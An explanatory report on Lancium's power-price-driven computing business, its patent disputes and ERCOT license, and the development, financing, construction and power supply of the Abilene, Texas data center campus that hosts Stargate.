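# Lancium and the Abilene, Texas Data Center Campus Behind Stargate

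## Lancium's beginnings and its method of running computers around the price of power

Lancium is a Texas energy company that supplies land and grid connections to very large data centers. Its campus in Abilene, in west Texas, became the first site of Stargate, the AI data center program that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced in January 2025. A separate company, Crusoe, built the data centers there. The campus matters because AI developers want more electricity in one place than most grids can deliver quickly. In May 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking about 438 gigawatts (GW) of large users seeking connection, roughly 89 percent of them data centers, according to ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026). Lancium started out running Bitcoin machines and switching them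 off when power got expensive.

### The Texas power market

ERCOT's market covers about 90 percent of Texas, according to the local news site EnergyCapitalHTX. ERCOT must balance supply and demand at every moment, and it does much of this through prices. The wholesale price of a megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy that a one-megawatt user consumes in an hour, differs from place to place and changes every few minutes. Texas had 40,739 megawatts (MW) of wind turbines in March 2026, the most of any state, according to ERCOT. When they produce more than nearby users and power lines can take, the local price falls, sometimes below zero, so that a generator pays to get rid of its power. When the wind drops on a hot evening, the price can jump to hundreds of dollars per MWh or more. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) describes the Texas system as an "energy-only" market, meaning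 that power plants are paid for the energy they sell and get no general payment for existing. They recover a large part of their costs during the hours when prices are high.

A power user, called a "load" in the industry, can also buy power in the day-ahead market. It has to pay for that power but does not have to use it, and can sell it back at the real-time price. The trial judge in *BearBox LLC v. Lancium LLC*, a patent suit against Lancium, set out these rules with the help of an expert witness (Williams, 2023).

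ERCOT also pays some loads to stand ready to cut their power use, one of several reserve products called ancillary services. An intermediary, the qualified scheduling entity, offers ERCOT a number of megawatts for particular hours. If ERCOT accepts, the load receives an "award" and is paid whether or not ERCOT ever calls for the cut. Because a load can only shed power that it is using, it has to draw at least the awarded amount during those hours, even at a loss, and it cannot sell that power back. Lancium's main patent centers on this requirement.

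### From wind farms to the grid

Michael McNamara and Raymond Cline founded Lancium in November 2017. Cline had a doctorate in chemical physics and had been mining Bitcoin for himself since 2015. Williams found that they planned to put Bitcoin-mining computers beside wind farms and connect them "behind the meter", meaning directly to the turbines on the customer's side of the grid connection.

Bitcoin machines suit such a place well. Each one repeatedly guesses at a numerical puzzle to earn a share of newly issued coins. An owner who stops a machine loses only the income from the idle hours, because no customer is waiting and no half-finished job is ruined. Lancium would run the machines at full power when electricity was cheap and turn them down when it was expensive, so that the wind farm could sell its output to the grid at the higher price. McNamara and Cline described this scheme in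 a patent application with a priority date of January 2018. In May 2018, Lancium registered with ERCOT as a market participant, which gave it access to price data.

By October 2018, Lancium was running 120 machines at a research site on Thomas Road in Houston, using modified software from two outside suppliers, and had shown the system to an investor. The machines ran on ordinary electricity, which Lancium bought from the retailer Calpine at the market price.

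Lancium changed direction in the spring of 2019. At a lunch on or before 2 May, two cryptocurrency developers told McNamara that ERCOT's payments for flexible demand could work as a discount on grid power. Within about a week, Lancium's finance chief asked Calpine how to take part. A consultant then introduced Lancium to MP2 Energy, which became its scheduling entity. Lancium signed a fixed-price contract with Calpine on 14 August, and two days later McNamara wrote to Cline that they now had "two revenue sources: Bitcoin mining and selling power back to the grid". ERCOT made its first award to Lancium on 26 August.

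Under the wind-farm plan, the wind farm gained from price spikes and Lancium got cheap power. On the grid, with power bought in advance at a fixed price, Lancium could keep the gain from a price spike itself, also earn reserve payments, and put machines wherever it could get a connection. Other companies could use the method too. In a press release, Lancium (2020) said that it had developed its software for wind farms and that operators of traditional data centers had since taken an interest.

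### How Smart Response works

Lancium began writing its own control software in 2019 and later named it Smart Response. According to the appeals court's opinion in *BearBox LLC v. Lancium LLC* (Stoll, 2025), as of 1 May 2019 the software took signals from a wind farm and from ERCOT, the real-time price of power, the price of Bitcoin, and the power that the machines were drawing. It also took the Bitcoin network's hash rate, which is the speed at which the network's machines are guessing, and its block height, which is the number of blocks of transactions completed so far.

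Lancium used such data to work out a breakeven price for each type of machine, the power price above which running it costs more than it earns. A machine that earns *r* dollars an hour and draws *p* megawatts breaks even at *r*/*p* dollars per MWh. One that draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, and earns 37.5 cents an hour breaks even at $125 per MWh. The breakeven price rises with the price of Bitcoin and falls when more machines join the network, because each then earns a smaller share of the coins. Older, less efficient models have lower breakeven prices, so they are the first to become unprofitable as power prices rise.

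The software also received a limit on how much power the site could use at that moment. It then set a target between zero and that limit and sent instructions to some or all of the machines to suspend or restart. It adjusted the target whenever the limit changed. Lancium said ramping up or down could take as little as five seconds.

Slides that Lancium presented in October 2023, which the Energy Systems Integration Group published as ESIG's *Controllable Loads as a Resource* (2023), give a real breakeven to work with: $125 per MWh for the S19, a common Bitcoin machine. Take a 100 MW mine full of them and let the price go to $500 for an hour. Running would use $50,000 worth of power to produce $12,500 worth of Bitcoin. By stopping, the owner saves the difference:

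100 MW × 1 hour × ($500 − $125) = $37,500

Stopping is still more profitable if the owner bought the power earlier at a fixed price, because the owner can sell the 100 MWh back for $50,000 and gives up $12,500 in coins. But if ERCOT has made an award for that hour, the mine must keep the awarded megawatts running.

A second part of the software responds to the grid's frequency. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, typically because a power plant has failed. The same slides include a recording from January 2022 of a Bitcoin mine controlled by Smart Response. When the frequency fell to 59.84 hertz, the software shut down more than 12,000 machines, cutting the mine's consumption from 150 MW to under 100 MW in seconds. The machines came back on once the frequency recovered.

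This evidence comes from Lancium and covers a single event. The recording is good support for the speed of the response. The slide's claim that the mine also brought the frequency back to normal is harder to accept, because a cut of about 50 MW is small on a grid that carries tens of thousands of megawatts, and other reserves respond to the same dip.

### Controllable load resources

ERCOT has a formal category for loads that can behave this way. A Load Resource, as defined in ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026), is any registered load able to provide ancillary services or to supply energy by cutting demand. A *controllable* load resource, or CLR, must also follow ERCOT's instructions to raise or lower its demand in steps, whereas a simpler resource just shuts off. In a court exhibit later quoted by Greer (2024) in *NPRR Comments*, Lancium described the signal as a new target every five minutes,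 with intermediate values about every five seconds to mark the path between targets. A CLR must also react by itself to trouble on the grid, such as the sudden loss of a power plant, and its operator must demonstrate all these abilities to ERCOT before it qualifies.

The category had existed since 2004, but it included no load without its own generation until June 2020, when Lancium and MP2 Energy (2020) announced the first. MP2 was by then a Shell subsidiary. Lancium's campus at Fort Stockton, in West Texas, qualified in 2022. In its announcement, Lancium (2022) reported that the site had cut its power use during that summer's demand peaks, but gave no megawatt or dollar figures. Two weeks later the company began selling Smart Response to other miners, saying it could lower power costs by about half or more, but again published no accounts to support the claim.

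In a May 2022 paper for an ERCOT task force, Lancium (2022) wrote that large traditional data centers were usually reluctant to curtail, while Bitcoin miners were willing. This left open whether AI computing could be as flexible. Lancium also explained that cutting a load can cost more than generating extra power. If a spare generator can supply power for $50 and a miner would lose $200 by stopping, ERCOT should start the generator. Lancium asked ERCOT to consider the price bids of CLRs when making such choices.

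### The patent on minimum power

Lancium protected its methods with a family of patents. The one that caused most of the trouble is US patent 10,608,433 (the '433 patent), which McNamara and Cline obtained on 31 March 2020. It grew out of the August 2019 award. Cline testified that when he received the award, he realized Lancium was now obliged to consume the power that ERCOT might want to cut. The company began making sure that its machines always used at least that much, and it filed the first patent application two months later.

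The patent's central term is a "power option agreement". Williams defined it as a deal in which a load gives a power company or grid operator the option to cut its supply by up to an agreed amount during an agreed time. The load must use at least that amount during that time unless the other side exercises the option. Claim 1 covers a group of grid-powered computers with a control system. The system monitors conditions such as prices and receives data listing time intervals, each with a minimum level of power. For each interval, it sets a consumption target that takes the conditions into account and is never below the minimum, then instructs the computers accordingly. For example, if ERCOT has awarded a mine 20 MW between two and three o'clock, the target for that hour can be 20 MW or 60 MW, depending on the price, but not 10 MW.

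Turning computers off when power is expensive is therefore only part of the claim. Its distinguishing feature is the minimum. ERCOT imposes such a minimum on anyone who sells it this kind of reserve, so Lancium could argue that a competitor infringed the patent by taking part in a public market program.

### The lawsuits

Within months, in August 2020, Lancium sued Layer1, a West Texas Bitcoin miner backed by the investor Peter Thiel. The suit concerned what CoinDesk's *PayPal Co-founder, DCG-Backed BTC Mining Firm Layer1 Accused of Patent Infringement* (2020) described as patented technology for adjusting a mine's power use. The two sides settled, and the case closed in March 2021, according to Patexia's *Lancium LLC v. Layer1 Technologies, Inc*.

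In May 2023 Lancium sued a larger company, U.S. Data Mining Group, which traded as US Bitcoin. Lancium's *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2023) accused it of infringing seven patents. One set of accusations concerned mines behind the meter at power plants, including a site with access to about 280 MW at a wind farm in Upton County. The other concerned ancillary services and US Bitcoin's own curtailment software, Reactor, which adjusted each machine according to its profitability. According to Patsnap's *Lancium v. U.S. Data Mining Group*, Lancium dropped the case in January 2024 without prejudice, so it could sue again. Neither suit ended in a final judgment on how far the patents reached.

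Lancium was the defendant in the BearBox case. Austin Storms, who designed shipping containers for Bitcoin machines, sued the company in 2021, arguing that he was the true inventor, or at least a co-inventor, of what the '433 patent covered. He had met McNamara at a mining conference in Boston on 3 May 2019 and sat across from him at dinner. Six days later he emailed McNamara a product sheet, a diagram of his control system, hardware specifications and a spreadsheet that simulated when to mine and when to sell power, but the two never spoke again.

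Some evidence supported Storms. A few days after the dinner, he texted a friend that Lancium wanted his logic for curtailing machines and had no software team yet. File data showed that Cline downloaded the spreadsheet the day it arrived. The dates also did not rule out his claim, since Lancium came to its own insight about minimum power only in August, after the dinner.

Storms lost because nothing he could produce contained that insight. His software compared the power price with the breakeven and turned all the machines on or off together. He admitted that none of the documents he sent required the system to use a particular amount of power for a particular time. The only power figure in his code was an estimate entered by hand, plus a 5 percent margin. His email did match parts of the claim, such as watching prices and controlling computers by them, but Williams found that Lancium had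 come up with these on its own before it met Storms.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the result in January 2025. Judge Stoll saw merit in Storms's complaint that the trial judge had wrongly excluded as hearsay his account of what he told McNamara at dinner. But Storms's lawyers had never put on record what he would have said, so the appeals judges could not tell whether it would have mattered. They also rejected his claim under Louisiana law that Lancium had taken his property, because as he had pleaded it, it was in effect a patent claim.

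### The challenge from OBM and Cholla, and the free license

In September 2023, OBM, Inc. and Cholla Energy asked the US patent office's appeal board to cancel Lancium's '433 patent. They relied mainly on an earlier patent application, Montalvo, for a system that pays customers to reduce demand. Lancium answered that Montalvo's customers could opt out at any time and so never committed to using a minimum amount of power. The board agreed and declined to open a review in March 2024 (Hagy, *OBM, Inc. & Cholla Energy LLC v. Lancium LLC*, 2024). It refused a rehearing in June (GreyB, *OBM, Inc. et al. v. LANCIUM LLC*).

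Lancium's opponents then used the winning argument against it. In November 2024, Clayton Greer of Cholla Petroleum proposed a change to ERCOT's rules, which already let a scheduling entity move an obligation from one load to another resource that it represents. Greer called this an opt-out and wanted the rules to make it explicit. He reasoned that, by Lancium's own account of its patent, the patent could not cover ERCOT's CLR program. His argument has a weakness, because a load that keeps its award must still draw the minimum, whatever else its scheduling entity could have arranged. Sigale (2024) replied for Lancium in *NPRR Comments* that only a federal court could decide what infringed, and that the proposal dealt with only one of several patents.

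Lancium lost challenges to two other patents. According to GreyB's *Cholla Energy LLC et al. v. LANCIUM LLC*, the board agreed to review one on powering data centers from unused energy, and in February 2025 Lancium disclaimed it and asked for judgment against itself. That patent was one of the seven Lancium had asserted against U.S. Data Mining Group. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the board found the challenged claims of the other patent, on flexible data centers behind the meter, obvious in light of earlier work.

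The underlying complaint was about competition. Greer wrote that Lancium's assertions had had a "chilling effect" on companies that might otherwise have become CLRs. ERCOT's general counsel, Seely (2025), in *ERCOT Lancium Patent License Agreement Disclosure*, told the board more cautiously that the patents "may be acting as a barrier to entry". Neither named a company that had stayed away or estimated how many had. The patents cannot fully explain the small number of CLRs, since no load on its own had qualified in the sixteen years before Lancium did, but a miner who read Lancium's complaints would have had good reason to hesitate.

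Lancium removed the obstacle itself. It gave up the unused-energy patent, agreed on terms with ERCOT two weeks later, on 27 February 2025, and signed a license with ERCOT on 10 April. McNamara explained the decision in a statement carried by EnergyCapitalHTX, saying that letting the Texas market operate freely was worth more to the grid's long-term reliability.

The license is free and lasts until the final patent expires. It covers every current or future US patent of Lancium's that a load might need to register as a CLR or provide ancillary services in the ERCOT region. The schedule attached to ERCOT and Lancium's *Patent License Agreement* lists 29 issued patents, including the '433 patent and all the others from the U.S. Data Mining suit. Lancium also gave up claims for past infringement in the region. ERCOT's *License of Lancium Patents for Controllable Load Resources* (2025) extends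 these rights to every company that has registered as a CLR or later does, with no further paperwork. Greer withdrew his proposal four days after the signing. Lancium keeps its rights on other grids, and in Texas the automatic sublicense does not cover a mine that never registers as a CLR.

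## Developing the Abilene campus: land, contracts, construction and tenants

### Why Abilene

Lancium announced the Abilene campus in December 2021, three months after it reported breaking ground at Fort Stockton. Abilene is a city of about 129,000 people, 180 miles west of Dallas, in a region with more wind power than it can easily use. In McKinsey's interview *The AI infrastructure of the future*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, attributed the surplus to a tax credit that encouraged developers to put wind and solar farms where they would produce the most, even far from buyers and transmission lines.

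In its *ESIG LLTF Presentation* (2025), Lancium listed what it looks for in a site: the market's rules, how much power the grid can supply there, the available land, and the "congestion basis", the price difference between places caused by crowded power lines. McNamara told CoinDesk (2021) that Abilene offered wind and solar, a good workforce and room to grow. The campus would start at 200 MW and could expand to more than 1 GW.

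The site was about 800 acres, mostly mesquite scrub. Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion there over 20 years, according to Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021). The city and county granted tax relief, and the city annexed the land as part of the deal. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development body, dates the annexation to 2021 in its *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025).

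### From Bitcoin to AI

Lancium first described the campus as a place for Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive computing. In March 2022, CleanSpark, a large miner, agreed to take 200 MW at Lancium's sites, with an option on 300 MW more, and expected the first 50 MW by the end of that year (CleanSpark, 2022). The agreement is good evidence of the kind of customer Lancium wanted. It is not good evidence of a plan to put those machines in Abilene, because CleanSpark mentioned only "West Texas" and Fort Stockton.

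Lancium also had a scientific computing business, Lancium Compute, which had donated more than 45 million core hours (one processor core working for an hour) to researchers through the OSG Consortium (2022). It planned to sell computing from Abilene for less than the big cloud companies charged. The campus was therefore never meant only for Bitcoin, although nobody in 2021 planned for a single AI customer to fill it.

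Lancium's president, Ali Fenn, explained the change to CNBC in July 2024, in an article carried by NBC DFW. She said that in 2018 Bitcoin mining was the only large load suited to remote places with plenty of renewable power, because most data centers had to be near cities and their users. AI developers now cared more about getting a very large amount of power in one place. Mining had also become less attractive after a scheduled "halving" in April 2024 cut the number of new coins that miners earn for each block.

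Lancium's earlier plan for a Bitcoin campus gave it a head start. It had built a 200 MW substation in 2022, before it had an AI tenant, and expanded it in 2024. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers, judges in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the substation was enough to run the first two AI buildings. Those buildings needed about as much power as Lancium had planned for the first stage of the Bitcoin campus.

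### Who does what

Crusoe had also started in Bitcoin mining. It became known for running mining machines on gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. In July 2024, it announced that it would build a 200 MW AI data center on Lancium's campus and later expand to 1.2 GW (Crusoe, 2024).

Lancium owns the campus and leases part of the land to Crusoe. According to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025), Lancium provides only the land and the power infrastructure. Crusoe designs and builds the data centers and owns them with its investors. Oracle leases the buildings, installs its own Nvidia chips and provides the computing to OpenAI, which uses it to train and run its models.

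The arrangement spreads the cost, but each company depends on the next. Lancium earns money from land and power without buying chips, but it has to spend on substations years before a campus is full, and most of its Abilene business depends on one developer. Crusoe and its investors have a large tenant on a long lease, but they bear the risk that construction will run late or over budget.

Oracle is more exposed. Its lease runs for 15 years, according to the investment researcher Sacra, but Nvidia releases a better generation of chips every year or two. If OpenAI cut back, Oracle would need another customer for aging machines. So far, older chips have stayed in demand. Oracle said in September 2026 that customers had renewed or rebought expiring chip capacity at 20 percent above the old price, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. But Oracle's finances were strained in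 the same quarter, with $28.45 billion spent on capital projects and negative free cash flow of nearly $5.4 billion, as reported in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

OpenAI gets a large amount of computing power without paying for the buildings and chips up front. It gives up some control, because a delay at Lancium, Crusoe or Oracle also delays OpenAI's models.

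### How Abilene became the first Stargate site

Abilene's first intended AI user was Elon Musk's company xAI. Oracle and Crusoe discussed a design for xAI under the code name Project Ludicrous, according to a report by The Information that Siegler quotes in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*. Musk decided to build his own data center in Memphis instead, and Oracle began developing the site for OpenAI in June 2024, the month construction started. Siegler himself dates xAI's withdrawal to July.

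OpenAI could not rent directly from Oracle because its contract made Microsoft its only cloud provider. Siegler writes that Microsoft therefore first agreed to rent the capacity and pass it on to OpenAI. Oracle and OpenAI later replaced this with a direct arrangement. *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in January 2025 so that OpenAI could use other providers, as long as Microsoft had the first chance to supply the capacity.

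That month, on the second day of Donald Trump's new term, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House and pledged up to $500 billion for data centers across the United States. Crews had already been working at Abilene for seven months. Stargate took over a project that Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle had started for other reasons, so its early progress is weak evidence of how quickly the partners can start a site from scratch. In April 2026, Abilene was still the only one of seven US Stargate sites in operation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

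### Paying for the buildings

A separate joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the data center investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure financed the buildings. The $3.4 billion first phase covered two buildings with 206 MW. It included a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). In May 2025 the partners added $11.6 billion for six more buildings, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*. That brought the venture to $15 billion.

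Banks led by JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for the second phase, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The two loans add up to $9.4 billion, or about 63 percent of the total. Lenders could accept that much debt because the tenant had committed to a long lease on the whole campus before the buildings existed.

Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's cost, $31.2 billion, is about twice the size of the venture because it includes Oracle's chips. Epoch AI did not add up invoices. As its *Methodology* explains, it applies the same rate to every site: $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. IT power is the power available to the computers alone. For Abilene's 824 MW, that works out as:

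0.824 GW × $26 billion ≈ $21.4 billion for computing equipment

0.824 GW × $12 billion ≈ $9.9 billion for construction

Epoch AI's construction figure looks low and is best read as a rough estimate of what a site of this size costs. Lochmiller told Ghaffary and colleagues that building the site would cost Crusoe about $12 billion, excluding chips, and the venture raised more than that. The development corporation put total capital investment at more than $47 billion but did not break it down.

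The high price of AI chips also makes it less worthwhile to switch them off. If Oracle spreads $26 billion per gigawatt over five years of constant use, the equipment alone costs about $590 for every MWh it consumes. An AI operator would therefore need an electricity price far above the S19 Bitcoin machine's $125 breakeven, or a payment for stopping, to justify leaving its chips idle.

### How fast the buildings came into use

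Crusoe has made speed its main selling point. Crusoe (2025) declared the first phase live on 30 September 2025 and said it had connected the first two buildings to power within a year of starting construction in June 2024. A building with power still needs chips, which technicians have to install and test. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025.

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 31 May 2024. It dates full operation of the first building to about 26 September 2025, almost 16 months later, and of the second to 24 December 2025, almost 19 months after clearing began. A satellite image from late September still showed trucks and construction equipment beside the second building. Oracle (2025) reported in a fact sheet dated a week before Crusoe's announcement that one building was running and work continued on the other seven, which supports Epoch AI's dates.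 Crusoe may well have connected both buildings within a year, but OpenAI did not have full use of them until several months later.

Abilene was not the fastest project of its time. According to Siegler, xAI built its Memphis facility, with about 100,000 chips, in 122 days, although reports differed on how complete it was. The argument that Abilene was built quickly depends more on the size of the whole campus.

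The other six buildings took longer than planned. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to complete them in mid-2026. In March 2026, Oracle denied that the planned capacity was late, but later that month Crusoe (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the completion date. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings began operating around 23 May 2026. In late July, the remaining four had roofs, and crews were still fitting them out.

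On 10 September 2026 Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, to its customer. He also said that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. Oracle had installed 131,000 chips there in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. The two quarters total about 200,000 chips, enough to fill four buildings at 50,000 each, which fits well with Epoch AI's dates for the third to sixth buildings.

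There is no such confirmation for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they were operating by 1 November 2026, based on how long an earlier building took. In March 2026 the eighth building looked much as the third had in September 2025, about seven months before the third came into use. If the estimate is right, the full campus took 29 months, and its last buildings came into use about four months after the original target.

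### Measuring the site from outside

Epoch AI estimates the site's computing power from satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements, because neither Oracle nor OpenAI publishes a running count. The images show when crews clear land, finish roofs and install cooling equipment. The permits include floor plans, generator sizes and expected completion dates.

Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating power because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. The images of Abilene show rows of large chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of one chiller from its size and fans, multiplies by the number of chillers, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power. It then multiplies the IT power by a further allowance for cooling and electrical losses to get the power the whole facility needs.

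The method can be quite inaccurate at a site where nothing else is known. Abilene is easier to estimate because Epoch AI had six sources to compare. Their figures for total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW goes to the computers. The eight buildings therefore have 824 MW of IT power and a total capacity of 1,176 MW, which Crusoe and others round to 1.2 GW.

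To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Each of Abilene's newer chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 50,000 per building make about 127,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.02 million for the campus. The 50,000 figure comes from Crusoe, which wrote that each building could run 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". Epoch AI reads this as 50,000 single chips, because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips and 50,000 racks would hold 3.6 million, far more than a building's power supply could support.

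In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that four buildings were probably operating. After Oracle said that only 200 MW was in use, Epoch AI revised its count for that month to two.

At the latest count by Epoch AI, Abilene ranks third among known AI data centers by IT power and second by computing power:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
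| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Abilene uses less power than New Carlisle, where Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic, but has more computing capacity because Amazon's own chips deliver less peak speed per megawatt. Colossus 2 is well ahead of Abilene on these figures, although Oracle had said that Abilene would be the world's largest "supercluster" when complete. The ranking covers only sites that Epoch AI has found, and Epoch AI estimates that its database holds about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

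### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced a "potential" 600 MW expansion next to the campus, but they never signed a lease for it. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the companies had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had considered expanding Abilene but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect", but its reply dealt with the eight existing buildings and its wider agreement to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle did not say whether the lease for the expansion had been dropped.

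Unnamed sources gave other explanations. Tom's Hardware also described a winter storm that had disrupted the liquid cooling and shut down several buildings for days, although Epoch AI counted only two in operation at the time. The Information reported that the real obstacle was power, which would not reach the expansion site for about another year. By then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Rubin, and OpenAI would be stuck with older ones.

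The delay in getting power is a plausible reason to look elsewhere. The argument about chips is weaker, because a building that opens later can use newer chips, as Epoch AI expects Microsoft to do on the same site. The argument would hold only if Oracle's offer had tied OpenAI to the older generation, and no one has published the offer's terms.

Crusoe then needed a new tenant. Nvidia paid it a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, aiming to keep out chips from its rival AMD, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. On 27 March, three weeks after the first report, Crusoe announced that it would build the site for Microsoft. O'Brien (2026) noted in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* that this made Microsoft and OpenAI neighbors just as they were growing apart. Microsoft still owned about 27 percent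 of OpenAI.

Microsoft's part is 900 MW, larger than the one OpenAI turned down. It has two buildings, each with 336 MW of IT power, and its own gas plant. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* puts the start of operations at the two buildings in September and November 2027, based on completion dates in regulatory filings. With Rubin chips, they would provide about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, almost 50% more than the eight Stargate buildings, while using less power.

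The change of tenant did Lancium little harm. Baxtel's *Lancium* reports that the company bought the land under the two buildings in 2025. Crusoe found a new tenant for them within weeks of losing OpenAI. But Microsoft's site will have a power plant with enough capacity to meet its total demand, so Microsoft's arrival is better evidence of demand for land in Abilene than of demand for Lancium's grid connection.

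## Supplying power at Abilene, and the effects on the area

### The grid connection

Power reaches the campus on high-voltage lines. Lancium's two substations lower the voltage, underground cables carry the power to the buildings, and equipment there lowers the voltage again for the chips. Mortenson, the contractor that built the substations, gives the dates in *Abilene Data Center Development*.

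The smaller substation takes power from a 138-kilovolt (kV) line. Mortenson began building it in May 2022 to deliver 200 MW, and expanded it in late 2024 with a large transformer from a nearby site. The larger substation can deliver 1 GW. It connects to the 345 kV network around Mulberry Creek, according to *Hype or Hyperscale* (2026), an analysis by Grid Status, which tracks power markets. Work on the substation began in the second quarter of 2025, and the first of its five transformers went live on 19 December. Large transformers were hard to get, so Mortenson used temporary units for three of the five. The substation reached full capacity on 10 March 2026.

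Lancium (2025) expected to have 1.2 GW online by the end of 2025 but finished about ten weeks late. The delay probably had little effect, because Epoch AI counts only two of the eight buildings as operating in March 2026, and at about 147 MW each they could draw at most 294 MW.

### The gas plant: backup or regular supply?

Crusoe also built a gas plant beside the first two buildings. In air permit papers for the plant's owner, Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, listed five Titan 350 turbines, made by a company called Solar Turbines, and five LM2500 turbines from GE:

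5 × 38 MW + 5 × 34.1 MW = 360.5 MW

The papers also list 62 diesel generators totaling about 170 MW. Together, the turbines and generators could supply less than half of the campus's 1,176 MW.

Accounts of the plant's purpose differ. Crusoe wrote in *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) that the turbines would "ultimately" provide backup power, in place of dirtier diesel generators. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing sites, also describes the plant as backup and adds that it will not connect to the grid. But Meszaros's papers put each turbine's running time at 8,760 hours a year, or every hour, while limiting the diesel generators to 100 or 150 hours. Lancium's slides give a third purpose for gas at its sites, as "bridge power" until the grid connection is ready.

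The Abilene campus had little need for temporary bridge power because only one building was in full operation until late December 2025, and the 200 MW substation could supply it. The second building came into full use five days after the larger substation's first transformer went live.

The plant has run since then, at least in part. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the environmental news outlet Floodlight, includes thermal images of one turbine running in late March 2026. In April, Epoch AI described the campus's supply as a mix of gas and grid power. By then the substations could deliver far more power than the buildings in use needed, so the turbine was not running for lack of a grid connection. The run may have been a test, or gas may have been cheaper than grid power that day.

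Lancium estimates that power from a simple gas turbine costs $65 per MWh, including the cost of the machine, while power delivered from the West Texas grid costs $79. That difference gives Crusoe a reason to run the turbines regularly. Grid Status expects the plant to run mostly in summer and winter, when grid prices are high, and less in spring and fall. Crusoe's lawyers at Husch Blackwell also advised on selling private power to the tenants, which may suggest regular use, although a standby service could need the same advice.

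A pending application would let the five GE turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year each, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. This fits the backup role better, since diesel would keep the turbines running if the gas supply failed.

The plant is best described as a backup power source that its owner may also run whenever doing so is profitable. Crusoe has not released a record of the plant's operating hours, without which it is impossible to tell how often that happens.

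Microsoft's neighboring site will depend much more on its own power. Crusoe plans to pair the 900 MW plant there with batteries. Floodlight found an application for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators at Abilene. These are most likely for Microsoft's site, since the eight Stargate buildings already have their grid connection.

### Does the campus run on wind?

Crusoe wrote that its grid connection allows the campus to draw "primarily" on the region's renewable energy, and that much of Abilene's wind power goes to waste. In the McKinsey interview, Lochmiller said that power prices in some congested places were below zero 25 to 30 percent of the time. But an AI campus also needs power when prices are not negative.

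Grid Status tested the claim with ERCOT's records of individual wind farms. It added up the power that farms west of Abilene, including those on the same 345 kV network, could have produced but had to hold back. The farms did waste power, mostly in spring, when demand is low and the wind is strong. But even in the weeks with the most wasted wind, the full campus would still need power from the wider grid.

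A contract with a wind farm would not change this. A company can buy enough wind power to match its annual use and still rely on gas plants on calm nights, because the contract determines who pays whom, not which plants are running. Lancium offers to arrange such contracts and lets each customer choose a target for carbon-free energy. Its slides don't specify a target or a wind farm for Abilene.

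The claim is therefore accurate about the campus's location but misleading about its power supply. The campus can use some wind power that would otherwise go to waste, but for most of the year it takes whatever mix the Texas grid is producing, plus any gas it burns on site. The wind surplus is likely to shrink as more large users arrive. Lancium expects wholesale prices in West Texas to average about $65 per MWh over the next five years, and it calls for more generation there in its slides.

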